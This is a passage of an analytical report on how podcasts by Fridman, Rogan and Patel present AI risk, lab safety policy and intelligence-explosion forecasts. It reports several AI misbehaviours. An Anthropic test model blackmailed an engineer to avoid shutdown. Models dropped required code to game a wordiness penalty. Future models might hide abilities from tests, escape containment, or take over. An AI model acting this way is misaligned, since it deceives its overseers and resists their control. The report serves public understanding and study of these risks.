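The sample is also limited because Fridman chose the guests. Most of the paired speakers never debated each other, so a few minutes of conversation might have cleared up some of the contradictions. The study does not assess who is right, and because the summaries leave out what Fridman said, it cannot measure how his questions affected what guests said. Koçak and colleagues praise his interviewing, which they say consistently probes guests' technical beliefs and values, but they offer this as their reason for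 choosing the podcast and did not test it.

They also found that pessimists gave slightly longer arguments, averaging 5.85 premises to the optimists' 5.47. They suggest that pessimists on the show may have felt they had more to prove.

### What lab leaders gain from the show

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, appeared in November 2024. He had recently published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty, and he wanted listeners to know that he was still worried. Two dangers concerned him most, according to the podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

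The first risk was misuse. Amodei thinks humanity has been lucky that few people are both highly capable and eager to commit mass murder, since someone with a doctorate and a good job has a lot to lose. AI could give the capability to people who have only the motive. The second risk was autonomy, the possibility that systems given long and complicated tasks would do things their makers did not want. Developers already find that correcting one behavior disturbs another. For example, when they penalized models for being too wordy, the models began leaving out parts of the code they were supposed to write. Amodei considers the problem solvable, much like making aircraft or medicines safe.

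He then spent about 15 minutes on Anthropic's safety policy, which sorts models into levels by how dangerous they are and tightens precautions as the levels rise. A chess program is at level 1, and the models of the time were at level 2 because they could not give much practical help with weapons of mass destruction. A level 3 model would make terrorists or other groups without a state's resources more dangerous, so Anthropic would guard it against theft and filter its answers. A level 4 model could help even a capable state and might be clever enough to hide its abilities during tests, so researchers would have to look inside it. Level 5 models would exceed humanity at these tasks. Amodei said he would not be surprised to reach level 3 the next year, and Anthropic introduced the level 3 protections in May 2025.

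Few news interviewers would let an executive explain a company policy at such length. Fridman helped by asking good technical questions, such as whether a model might manipulate Anthropic's own engineers, and whether researchers could build a box that a level 4 system could not escape. Amodei thought the box was the wrong approach and that it would be far better to build a model that did not need one.

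But the conversation also served Anthropic's interests, and nobody from a rival company was there to object. Fridman introduced the company as an outspoken advocate of safety whose model, Claude, often topped the rankings. Amodei gave his own account of why he had left OpenAI and denied that its deal with Microsoft was the reason. He told an audience that included many engineers what kind of people Anthropic hires, and mentioned that its research into the inner workings of models attracts recruits. He also set out the regulation he wanted, a few weeks after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill.

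Amodei said he had changed how he talks about risk because people who hear only about dangers think only about dangers, and describing what AI could achieve gives them something worth protecting. That may be true, but describing the benefits also gives a company that sells AI a more attractive message.

Amodei's most revealing remark was that companies cannot be trusted to keep their voluntary safety promises. He hoped Anthropic would keep its own, but he wanted a law that applied to everyone. Fridman agreed that the law should be "surgical," Amodei's word for narrowly targeted, and asked about Amodei's years at OpenAI rather than what Anthropic would do if one of its models reached a dangerous level while its competitors carried on. When Amodei later said he hoped companies would copy each other's good practices, Fridman called Anthropic a "clean experiment" in AI safety, repeating a phrase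 Amodei had just used.

Guests who appear on the show risk being quoted selectively. Before giving a date for AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, Amodei predicted that people would cut out his caveats and quote only the years. He then said that extending recent trends pointed to 2026 or 2027, but that this was "totally unscientific" and he did not fully believe it. The episode opens with a version of this passage that keeps his comment that such AI might still be a hundred years away but leaves out the other two caveats.

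Fridman has asked other lab leaders blunter questions. In March 2024, four months after OpenAI's board fired Altman and then took him back, Fridman suggested to him that whoever builds AGI first will have a lot of power, and asked, "Do you trust yourself with that much power?" The question also appears in the opening seconds of the episode. Altman replied that no one person should control AGI, and he conceded that the board's inability to make his dismissal stick was a failure of governance.

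In 2025, Fridman asked two Google executives for their p(doom), and neither gave a number. Sundar Pichai, Google's CEO, said in June that the underlying risk was pretty high, but he was optimistic because he expected people to unite against the danger if it grew. His optimism depends on the danger becoming obvious while there is still time to act. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in July that giving a number would imply precision that nobody has, but that the risk was not zero and probably not negligible.

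### Is he too gentle?

Critics say that Fridman gives powerful people a comfortable place to promote themselves. Some listeners to the Yudkowsky interview were glad that he let his guest speak, but complained more mildly that he avoided taking positions and seemed uneasy when Yudkowsky asked for his views.

Fridman defends his approach as a form of empathy. When he and Yudkowsky discussed steelmanning, he argued that understanding a belief involves giving it some chance of being true. Yudkowsky said he would rather people understood what he had said.

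Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, offers a more practical defense in *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman*. He thought Fridman had asked harder questions than expected and gotten many genuine answers. An interviewer has to get the best interview possible while still getting guests to agree to interviews, and Mowshowitz thought Fridman might be close to the limit of what someone with his skills could do.

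Keeping access to guests does not explain why Fridman skipped follow-up questions, though it is a good reason to be polite. He raised nuclear weapons twice with LeCun, who answered both times and did not seem to mind. The questions Fridman left out were no ruder, and earlier guests had already supplied several of them. For example, LeCun had warned him that locking up powerful models for security would let a few companies control what people read and hear. Eight months later, Amodei explained how Anthropic planned to lock up its models, and Fridman did not bring up LeCun's warning.

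## What has Joe Rogan's audience heard about AI danger?

Many of Joe Rogan's listeners chose a show about comedy and fighting, whereas Lex Fridman's chose one about science and engineering. Rogan's listeners hear about AI because he keeps raising it, often with guests who have no connection to the subject. Since 2023 he has also interviewed people who fear AI, people who profit from it, and Elon Musk, who does both.

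### Musk's warning

Musk came back to the show on October 31, 2023. That spring he had signed the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, and in July he had launched his own AI company, xAI. He told Rogan that AI was "maybe more dangerous than a nuclear bomb" and needed some kind of regulatory oversight, according to Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* (2023). He still thought a good outcome was most likely.

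Musk said an AI could come to believe that humanity should go extinct if its developers implicitly program it with the values of left-wing ideology, which he calls "the woke mind virus" and blames for the decline of downtown San Francisco. His example was Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement. Musk said an AI might agree with Knight that the world would be better without people and "engineer that outcome," but he did not explain how it would do so.

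As evidence that such values were already present, Musk cited a test in which ChatGPT wrote a favorable poem about Joe Biden and an unfavorable one about Donald Trump. Rogan called this "a little sketchy."

That was a reasonable reaction to the poems. Bias of this kind is easy to check, and listeners of any politics can see why it matters. But a slanted poem is very different from an AI that wants everyone dead, and Rogan didn't question in his reply whether one leads to the other.

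Musk's explanation also differs from the one Eliezer Yudkowsky gave on *Bankless*. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to give a powerful system any chosen goal, so its developers' politics hardly matter. If Musk is right, the remedy is a developer with better values, and he had just founded xAI, which promised to be one. He had said xAI would make its system "maximally curious," since a curious AI would find people interesting and keep them around. Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, objected that models cannot be curious because they are not sentient, though a system could behave as if it were curious without feeling anything. The larger problems are that Musk offered no method for making an AI reliably curious, and that an AI could find people interesting without treating them well, as scientists do with laboratory mice.

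The newspaper article also quoted a critic who was not on Rogan's show. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, had said a month earlier that "there's no science in X risk," meaning existential risk, and that governments should deal with the harms AI already causes.

### Two years of other guests

Sam Altman had been on the show a few weeks before Musk. He and Rogan talked about whether AI might govern better than politicians. Altman imagined a system that could talk to every citizen, learn what each wanted and look for policies that suited them all. Rogan liked the idea and has come back to it since.

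In December 2023, Rogan interviewed Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful product design. Raskin invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts so that a page never ends, and he regrets its effects. The three discussed this as well as AI's unexpected abilities, the speed of progress and the possibility of decoding animal communication, according to an automated summary, Deciphr AI's *Joe Rogan Experience #2076*. Harris and Raskin wanted governments worldwide to coordinate.

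Their case suited this audience. They argue that social media companies unintentionally made people anxious or angry by competing for attention, and that AI companies are now in a similar race with a more powerful technology. Almost every listener has used social media, so they can follow the claim that competition overrides good intentions without a technical background. But the example supports only that part of the argument for danger. Social media did a lot of damage while its owners remained in control of it, so it isn't evidence that AI could escape control.

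Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who are not related to Tristan Harris, gave the most official-looking warning. They run Gladstone AI, which was a four-person firm when the US State Department commissioned it in November 2022 to report on AI's risks. According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the firm interviewed more than 200 people working in and around AI and published its findings in March 2024. It recommended legal limits on the computing power companies can use to train a model. A listener could easily miss that the State Department paid for the report but did not adopt its conclusions.

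When the brothers first appeared, in 2024, they told Rogan that a model asked to repeat one word over and over would eventually start writing about its own suffering. They said lab employees called this "rant mode." The story is weak evidence of danger, because models learn from a great deal of fiction and confession, and text about suffering does not show that a system suffers or would resist control. The more relevant part of their account was that engineers had not intended the behavior and had to train it out. The brothers returned in April 2025 to talk mainly about Chinese spying on American labs and how easily an attacker could disable a data center.

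Between those two visits, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, told Rogan's audience that the real threat was regulation. He came on in November 2024, shortly after Trump's election, and celebrated the result. He said Biden administration officials had planned to let a handful of large companies build AI under close government control, leaving no room for start-ups. Rogan seemed to agree that this was alarming. Andreessen had an obvious financial interest in the question, but investors are not the only people who fear a few companies controlling AI. Yann LeCun expressed much the same fear to Fridman.

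Listeners who followed the show through mid-2025 heard that AI might wipe out humanity because it was too left-wing, because companies were racing, or because nobody could control it. Roman Yampolskiy made the last argument in July 2025. They also heard that officials were using such fears to take over an industry. Rogan did not bring these guests together, and each had two or three hours without an informed opponent.

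### Huang says it will not happen

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that frontier labs use to train their models. His interview with Rogan came out on December 3, 2025, and had 3.3 million views on YouTube by June 2026, according to Glasp's *Jensen Huang on AI, Technology Race, and NVIDIA's Impact* (2025). Huang was the most confident of Rogan's guests that people need not fear an AI takeover, and Rogan argued with him more than he had with Musk.

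Rogan brought up Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI goes badly with Jensen Huang, and compared it to a revolver with two of its ten chambers loaded, according to the transcript in wallstreetcn's *Jensen Huang's 10,000-Word Interview* (2025). Huang did not accept or reject the number. Asked where AI was heading, he said he was not sure and that nobody really knew. Rogan was surprised that the head of Nvidia didn't know, and asked who would.

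Huang replied that progress would be gradual and that extra computing power was making AI safer. He said models had become 100 times more capable in two years and used the extra power to break problems down, check their answers and do more research when an answer was uncertain. He compared this to cars, which have become both more powerful and safer to drive.

Rogan noticed that Huang was using "safety" to mean accuracy. Huang agreed that he meant a system that does what its users expect, with guardrails added. This was one of Rogan's best moments, because a model can be accurate without being safe. More careful reasoning helps a model pursue its goal with fewer mistakes, which would make a model with the wrong goal more dangerous.

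Huang's main argument was that everybody would have an AI, so no single system could surprise the rest. *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025) quotes him as saying that a dangerous AI would be "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead." His model was cybersecurity, where attackers keep improving but defenders share what they learn about each attack and repair the weakness together. If somebody else's AI tried something alarming, he said, his own AI would recognize it and protect him.

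LeCun had given Fridman nearly the same answer in 2024, and Fridman did not ask why anyone should trust the protective AIs. Rogan raised that question with Huang, telling him that people worried about AIs that stopped obeying humans, not about AIs fighting each other. When Huang said that this assumed there was only one AI, Rogan suggested that several might cooperate. He said that people fight because they are territorial primates, and that machines would have no such instinct. Paul Christiano had raised a similar possibility on *Bankless*.

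But Rogan then undermined his own point by saying that these AIs would see no reason to dominate anyone or acquire resources, since there would be enough energy for all. The usual argument for danger depends on the opposite premise, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek resources. Huang picked up on Rogan's claim and asked how an AI with no ego could want to harm people.

Rogan fell back on loss of control, saying he feared that humans would "no longer be the apex species on the planet." Huang replied, "I just think it's extremely unlikely." When Rogan said that people in *The Terminator* had said the same thing, Huang answered that the events of the film had not happened.

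They spent the next several minutes on consciousness, and Rogan brought up the best evidence in the conversation, though he didn't remember its source. He described an AI that learned from planted messages that an engineer was having an affair, and threatened to expose him when it faced being shut down. Anthropic had published this result in May 2025, from a deliberately artificial test of its model Claude Opus 4. Huang answered that the model had probably read novels in which people do such things, and that it was producing words that fit the pattern with no awareness of what it was doing.

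Huang may well have been right about the cause, but a system that learned blackmail from novels can still blackmail someone. If a company gives such a system access to email, the engineer has the same problem whether or not the system is conscious. Rogan came close to saying this when he asked what would happen if the imitation became perfect. He then described "doomers" as fearing a consciousness that people cannot control, and the two went back to trying to define consciousness. Neither separated being conscious from having a goal, so Huang could treat doubts about machine consciousness as doubts about the danger.

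Rogan knew too little to sustain his strongest objections, but he kept returning to the subject and objecting for nearly half an hour, even though Huang was a famous guest he plainly liked. That makes it hard to describe him as a host who agrees with every guest. Better preparation would have helped him. Someone who had read the blackmail study could have told Huang that the researchers did not ask the model to blackmail anyone.

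News reports gave readers different impressions of the same conversation. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Joe Rogan* (2025) led with Huang's admission that nobody "really knows" how AI will end up. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang tells Joe Rogan an 'AI doomsday is never...'* changed Huang's "extremely unlikely" to "never" in its headline.

### What does Rogan himself think?

Near the start of a June 2025 episode, Rogan spent about 12 minutes on AI safety. He was appalled that the House of Representatives had passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Seven months earlier, he had apparently sympathized with Andreessen's complaints about regulation. He did not connect the bill to those complaints, although Andreessen's firm was among those that wanted the federal government to override state AI laws.

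Rogan's quickest swing between hope and fear came in September 2026. He told the physicist Carlo Rovelli that his "crazy hope" was for people to "farm off" the work of government to AI, including relations between countries, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*. He thought this might end war, which may have been on his mind because Rovelli has campaigned for cuts in military spending. But he conceded that AI taking over the world would be horrifying.

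Amy Kremer, a conservative activist who chairs Humans First, a group that wants people to keep more control over AI, rejected Rogan's proposal. She told Fox News Digital that AI has no conscience and is not accountable to Americans, and that decisions about war must remain in human hands. Her point about accountability is the stronger one, because voters can remove a president who starts a bad war but might not be able to remove an AI if AI existential risk is real. Rogan's proposal would also give AI the control he had told Huang he was afraid of losing.

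Less than two weeks after the report of that conversation, West (2026) quoted Rogan telling the comedian Sam Morril, "I think we're in trouble," in *Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI*. Rogan compared AI to *1984*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. He said people thought the trouble was manageable because AIs were only breaking into websites, and asked what would happen when they took over the power grid. The researcher Jacob Coxon had recently quit Anthropic with a public warning, so alarm about AI was in the news.

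Rogan's policy views seem to change with the conversation. He has been suspicious both of regulating AI and of banning its regulation, and he has both hoped for and dreaded a government run by machines. But the hope and fear he expressed in September were his own. Rovelli and Morril are not AI specialists, and neither had come to persuade him of a view on AI.

Some of Rogan's beliefs have stayed fairly constant. He expects AI to become more powerful than any human institution, and told Huang that whoever first reached a certain threshold would have an enormous advantage. He also distrusts people who hold power, which explains why Andreessen's story about officials controlling AI and, a few months later, a ban on state AI laws could both worry him, and why he finds the idea of replacing politicians attractive. A listener who shared all of these beliefs could still favor a halt to development,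 an all-out race or an AI president.

### Altman on another comedian's show

Theo Von, a comedian from Louisiana, hosts *This Past Weekend*, which attracts many of the same young men as Rogan's show. He interviewed Trump during the 2024 campaign. Von is more openly emotional than Rogan and much less interested in arguing. When he talked to Altman in July 2025, he mostly asked how AI would affect people's lives.

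Altman told him about testing a new model. Someone had emailed Altman a question he did not fully understand, so he gave it to the model, which answered it perfectly. He said he felt useless. He also compared AI developers to the Manhattan Project scientists, who looked at what they had made and asked what they had done.

This was an unusually personal admission from the head of a frontier lab. It was also good publicity for the model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released about two weeks later. Von's audience heard that the model had shaken the man selling it, rather than the test scores an engineer listening to Fridman might have wanted. Altman's story illustrates the model's ability more than its danger, and he did not explain why a company that felt like the Manhattan Project should carry on.

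Altman's most practical warning was about privacy. He said many people, especially young ones, were using ChatGPT as a therapist or life coach, but their conversations lacked the legal protection given to what patients tell doctors, so a court could make OpenAI hand them over in a lawsuit. He thought the law should change. OpenAI was then fighting a court order to preserve users' chats, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, so the change would have helped the company too. The warning was still useful because listeners could act on it right away, which they couldn't do with a probability of extinction.

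### Who is listening

In surveys from around the 2024 election, Edison Research found that about four in five of Rogan's listeners were men and about half were aged 18 to 34. Roughly a third identified as independent or something else, slightly fewer as Republican, and a little over a quarter as Democrat. The audience was more politically mixed than Rogan's endorsement of Trump would suggest.

Most Americans who call themselves independents lean toward one party and usually vote for it. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which counted them with that party, found that about a fifth of Republicans regularly got news from Rogan, a far larger share than among Democrats. His audience therefore leans right, but it includes millions of people who do not identify with either party.

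Rogan himself favored Bernie Sanders in 2020 and endorsed Trump in 2024, but by October 2026 he was criticizing Trump over the war with Iran and immigration enforcement (Cartwright, 2026, *Joe Rogan Makes U-Turn as He Vows to Step Back From Politics*). He calls himself socially liberal and fiscally conservative (Inquisitr, 2026, *Joe Rogan says he no longer wants politicians on his podcast*).

Listeners like these matter more to AI policy than to a debate over abortion or guns, where most voters already know their party's position. AI divides both parties. Some Republicans want to help American companies beat China, while others, such as Kremer, want to restrain those companies. Without a clear signal from their party, people may rely more on someone they trust, and a politician who wants to regulate AI can look for support in either party. This suggests that Rogan could have influence, but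 it isn't evidence that he has had any.

### Has any of it changed policy?

The proposed ban on state AI laws is the best candidate for a policy decision that Rogan influenced. He attacked it in June 2025, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. The timing and the bipartisan vote are both consistent with his influence.

But opposition had begun before he spoke. Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress against the ban in May, and 17 Republican governors joined them in late June. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the final effort to remove the ban, wanted to protect children online and her state's law against AI copies of musicians' voices. These officials had their own reasons and direct access to senators. Rogan may have made it easier for Republicans to oppose something the White House supported, but showing this would require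 a lawmaker who credited the episode or a rise in calls to Congress soon after it. The victory was also incomplete, since Trump signed an order that December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In 2026 the administration began to regulate AI more heavily. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's latest models, which led Anthropic to shut off all public access to them. Trump also signed an order for the government to screen new models before release if their makers volunteered. Fortune (2026) links the restrictions on Anthropic to security concerns. Rogan had been voicing fears about AI for years by then, so his fears don't easily explain such a sudden change.

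Rogan has access to the White House. He was in the Oval Office with Trump in April 2026, and Trump had once phoned him while meeting with Huang. Some of his guests have even better access, including Huang, who told Rogan that the administration was there for him whenever he called with a request or a complaint. A chief executive with that access does not need a podcast to influence policy, though it may help him persuade the public.

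Rogan's largest effect on AI policy may have been unintentional. His endorsement may have helped Trump win in 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Nobody can say how many votes the endorsement moved, and AI was not the reason for it. Rogan has said he was thinking about the border and Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s plans to take on drug companies.

On December 1, 2026, Rogan told the comedian Bobby Lee that he no longer wanted politicians on the show. "It's a dirty business," he said, although he would still talk to "a few good people." He could keep inviting all the AI guests described here, because they were executives, investors and campaigners rather than elected officials, but his listeners would hear less from the people who vote on AI laws.

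## What do the Dwarkesh Podcast's technical interviews add?

When Joe Rogan raised an experiment in which an AI blackmailed an engineer, he knew too few details to stop Jensen Huang from dismissing it. Dwarkesh Patel prepares so that this rarely happens to him. For an October 2026 episode on chip-making, he spent two days in an Intel factory and published the flashcards he had used to learn the concepts. He also tests his objections on researchers before an interview.

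Patel states objections as his own, whereas Lex Fridman tends to attribute them to somebody else. Patel gives an example and then tells the guest which part of the answer he still doubts. "That is not the part I'm skeptical of," he told two guests who had answered a slightly different question. Listeners who can follow the vocabulary can therefore tell where he and the guest disagree. The writer Jasmine Sun recommended one of his episodes as "more weedsy" than the same guest's interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*.

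### A smaller audience that builds AI

There is no reliable public figure for the show's audience. Patel wrote in *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update* that "hundreds of thousands of people" learn about his sponsors from him. The website Castfox's automated estimate is 682,000 to 2.2 million listeners per episode. That range is very wide, and Castfox also describes the show as daily, although the latest two episodes it lists are 13 days apart. Patel's number is more believable, even though he has a reason to make it sound large.

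The advertisements are better evidence of who listens. Jane Street, a trading firm, uses them to recruit engineers. Two other regular sponsors sell software for testing code and for managing what AI agents may access. In the notes to Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), an interview with an OpenAI researcher, Jane Street invites listeners to a panel on whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, an event few advertisers would promote to Rogan's audience.

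Many of the guests also work on AI. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) explained that he had brought together John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and two other researchers in September 2026 to hear what was happening at the frontier. Persuading a few dozen such people could affect how labs behave more than reaching a million other listeners. This is the usual argument for the show's influence, and it is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

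### Yudkowsky and the reasons for hope

Patel interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky in April 2023, about a week after Fridman did. According to the notes to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Patel spent four hours trying to think of reasons AI might not kill everyone. For impatient listeners, the notes point to the 69 minutes in which the two debate Patel's main reasons.

Yudkowsky made the same argument as on *Bankless*. Patel's best objection was that language models learn from human writing, so they might begin with something close to human values. Yudkowsky replied, as he had to Fridman, that predicting people does not make a system similar to them.

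Patel also wanted forecasts that could prove Yudkowsky wrong before the catastrophe he expects. Yudkowsky offered few because he thinks the outcome is easier to predict than the path or the date, though later guests did give dates. This part of Yudkowsky's interview is titled "Predictions (or lack thereof)." The complaint is fair, because people can't test a theory in time if it predicts only the final catastrophe.

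### How AI research could speed itself up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, came on in June 2024 to discuss *Situational Awareness*, his long essay predicting AGI by about 2027. He got the date by extending two trends. The computing power behind the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were making each unit about three times as useful every year. Combined, the two gave a nearly tenfold gain each year, or close to ten-thousandfold over four years. He thought a gain that size would turn a chatbot into something like a remote employee, and that labs could then run millions of automated researchers and make a decade of progress in a year.

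Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take over the effort to build advanced AI. Patel objected that this would concentrate enormous power in a few officials, and that competing companies might be safer. Aschenbrenner answered that companies could not keep Chinese spies out, and that American institutions at least had a long record of restraining those in power. Patel's objection was only about how to respond to the forecast, and did not challenge the forecast itself. Aschenbrenner was starting an investment firm based on that forecast, so he stood to gain if others believed it.

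In the April 2025 episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander went through the steps by which AI could take over AI research. They had just published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how this could happen, with colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 and given up a claim to millions of dollars in shares rather than promise not to criticize the company, and Alexander writes a popular blog. Patel told them he had changed his mind about their thesis three or four times while preparing.

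The scenario's main quantity is a progress multiplier, the number of months of ordinary progress that fit into one month once AIs are helping. Kokotajlo's team made a guess for each stage:

- AIs that code better than any human make algorithms improve about 5 times as fast. Overall progress is only about 2.5 times as fast, because the supply of chips still grows at its usual pace.
- AIs that can do the whole job of a top researcher raise the multiplier for algorithms to about 25, or roughly two years of progress in a month.
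- Superintelligent researchers raise it to somewhere between the hundreds and 1,000.

Each stage shortens the wait for the next. This feedback is what people mean by an intelligence explosion, or by recursive self-improvement.

Patel doubted that a shortage of researchers was slowing AI progress. Friends at the labs had told him that only 20 or 30 people on a core team make the breakthroughs in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. He asked why Google had not moved all its best staff onto the problem if more people would help. He added that although one Napoleon was supposedly worth 40,000 soldiers, ten were not worth 400,000.

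Kokotajlo agreed, and his model already assumes that adding researchers soon stops helping. The gain comes mostly from thinking speed, which rises from 20 to 90 times a human's during the scenario, and from "research taste," the ability to choose the most informative experiments. The number 25 therefore depends heavily on how much more progress better taste can produce with a fixed supply of chips, and Kokotajlo had only a guess for that.

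Patel then asked how a million AIs would learn to work together, when people had needed thousands of years to invent the corporation. Alexander said that they would share the same goals, as ants in a colony do, and could copy human institutions. Patel still thought it might take five years, not the six to eight months in the scenario. Kokotajlo replied that at 50 times human speed, five years would be 250 years of experience. That speed helps only with problems that thinking can solve. If testing a new way of organizing research takes a month of computing, the AIs still have to wait a month.

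They disagreed most about the physical world. In *AI 2027*, superintelligences learn by building things in factories, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's *Bankless* story emails instructions to a laboratory. Alexander expected superintelligences to produce a million robots a month within about a year. American car factories took about three years to convert to making bombers in the Second World War, and he thought superintelligence could manage a similar conversion three times faster. Patel answered that some inventions need the whole economy to advance first. For example, a million geniuses in the 1960s might have had to invent modern chips before they could cure cancer.

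Kokotajlo asked when robots could keep industry running if every human died. The date matters because misaligned AIs would have a reason to keep people alive until then. Patel guessed 2040, assuming superintelligence arrived in 2028, and Kokotajlo pointed out that this was ten years instead of one. A later date would give people more time to notice and correct a problem, but it would not remove the danger.

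*AI 2027* reached far more people than Patel's listeners. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that about a million people visited its web page in the first few weeks and that video versions drew millions of views. Unlike Patel, *Bankless* found Kokotajlo an opponent. In its *LIMITLESS* (2025), he debated Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology that will spread only as fast as institutions can absorb it.

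### The case for a longer wait

Two weeks after the *AI 2027* episode, Patel interviewed Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In the episode, *AGI is still 30 years away*, they said they expected AGI in 2045 or later and thought an intelligence explosion implausible. In their view, smarter software is only one of many things the economy needs, and hardware, data and complementary inventions have to grow with it. They still expected the economy to eventually double every year or two.

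In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that useful AI agents would take about a decade. He said agents could not learn on the job as a new employee does, and that turning an impressive demonstration into a dependable product usually takes years. Patel suggested that AI might depart from past economic patterns because it replaces workers themselves. Karpathy replied that computers and smartphones had also seemed revolutionary, yet economic growth had stayed near 2% a year.

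The forecast from Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, was not much bolder. He said in November 2025 that an AI able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He thought models did well on tests but generalized much worse than people. When Patel pressed him on the company's plan to build superintelligence without releasing products first, Sutskever said he had come to see more value in letting the public watch AI improve, because people struggle to take seriously what they cannot see.

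### Patel changes his mind

Early in 2026, Patel would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

He had new evidence from inside the labs. METR, an independent evaluator, had spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's own use of AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from about $1,000 a day of AI coding help to over $7,000 in one summer.

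Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AIs had advanced fastest on problems whose answers can be checked. He thinks AI research is full of such problems. A lab wants training methods that work, even if they are inelegant, and it can often test whether they do. An AI that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore make rapid progress without a deep new theory.

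Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that people cannot reliably check whether a plan for aligning superintelligence would work. If he is right, AI would speed up capabilities research much more than safety research.

Paul Christiano came on the podcast three days after the essay. He had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen. He gave a 1 in 3 chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The mechanism was again automated research. Patel had long doubted that AIs could learn what they needed inside a data center, but Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely in one could be too capable for people to control.

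Christiano thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of working on a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, when the difficulty of checking their work matters most. He wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft, since China could otherwise steal a superintelligence and leave American labs unable to slow down. Aschenbrenner had feared the same theft but wanted a faster, government-run effort. Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if labs press ahead at full speed, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

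### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On November 27, 2026, Patel hosted a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) wrote in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that he had expected a debate, but that they agreed on much more than he thought.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about a "software-only singularity," in which AIs improve algorithms fast enough to make ten years of progress in about six months without more chips. Erdil gave this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. He accepted that AI would help with research but saw too little evidence that the feedback loop would last long. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. He thought full automation of AI research was slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, would "melt away" soon afterward.

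Because Patel now leaned toward Kokotajlo's side, Erdil supplied most of the skepticism about timelines. Patel overstated Kokotajlo's position by introducing him as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people would probably lose control within a couple of years unless somebody slowed the companies down substantially.

| | Kokotajlo | Erdil |
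|---|---|---|
| AI better than any human expert before 2029 | More than 50% | About 20% |
| Central date | Superintelligence in 2027 | Full automation in 2040 (median) |
| Predictions for 2027 | Superintelligence | AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed |

Erdil's median of 2040 is less reassuring than it sounds, because it is compatible with a 1 in 5 chance of upheaval within about two years (see the row above it). A median is only the date that the event is as likely to come before as after.

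This is why Erdil and Kokotajlo could agree that society needs a workable plan. Suppose an intelligence explosion would do 100 units of damage without a plan and 50 with a good one. The plan would prevent an expected 10 units of damage at Erdil's odds and at least 25 at Kokotajlo's, so both should want it even if its drawbacks amounted to 5 units. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may be necessary, since better relations would be useful whether superintelligence came in 2027 or 2040.

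But they did not agree on pausing now, which Erdil thinks is too early. In the same example, a pause that costs 15 units and prevents the same damage is worthwhile only at Kokotajlo's odds. Erdil may also have had a reason unrelated to probability, since Patel subtitled the episode "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Kokotajlo's colleagues want to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown.

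The two also disagreed about how future AIs would treat people, and whether the fact that today's AIs mostly seem nice is good evidence about that. Patel had raised a version of this question with Yudkowsky three and a half years earlier. People had far more AI behavior to look at by the time of this later discussion, but they still could not observe how a system acts once it no longer needs them.

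### How have the forecasts done?

In April 2025, Patel asked why models that had read nearly everything had not made a single discovery by connecting facts from different fields. Kokotajlo said nobody had seriously trained them to do this, and that critics kept saying AI was stuck on limitations that newer models soon overcame. In his November 2026 essay, Patel conceded the point for mathematics, where AIs had produced hundreds of important results and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AIs asking deep new questions, and answered that AIs had solved the prize problem without that ability.

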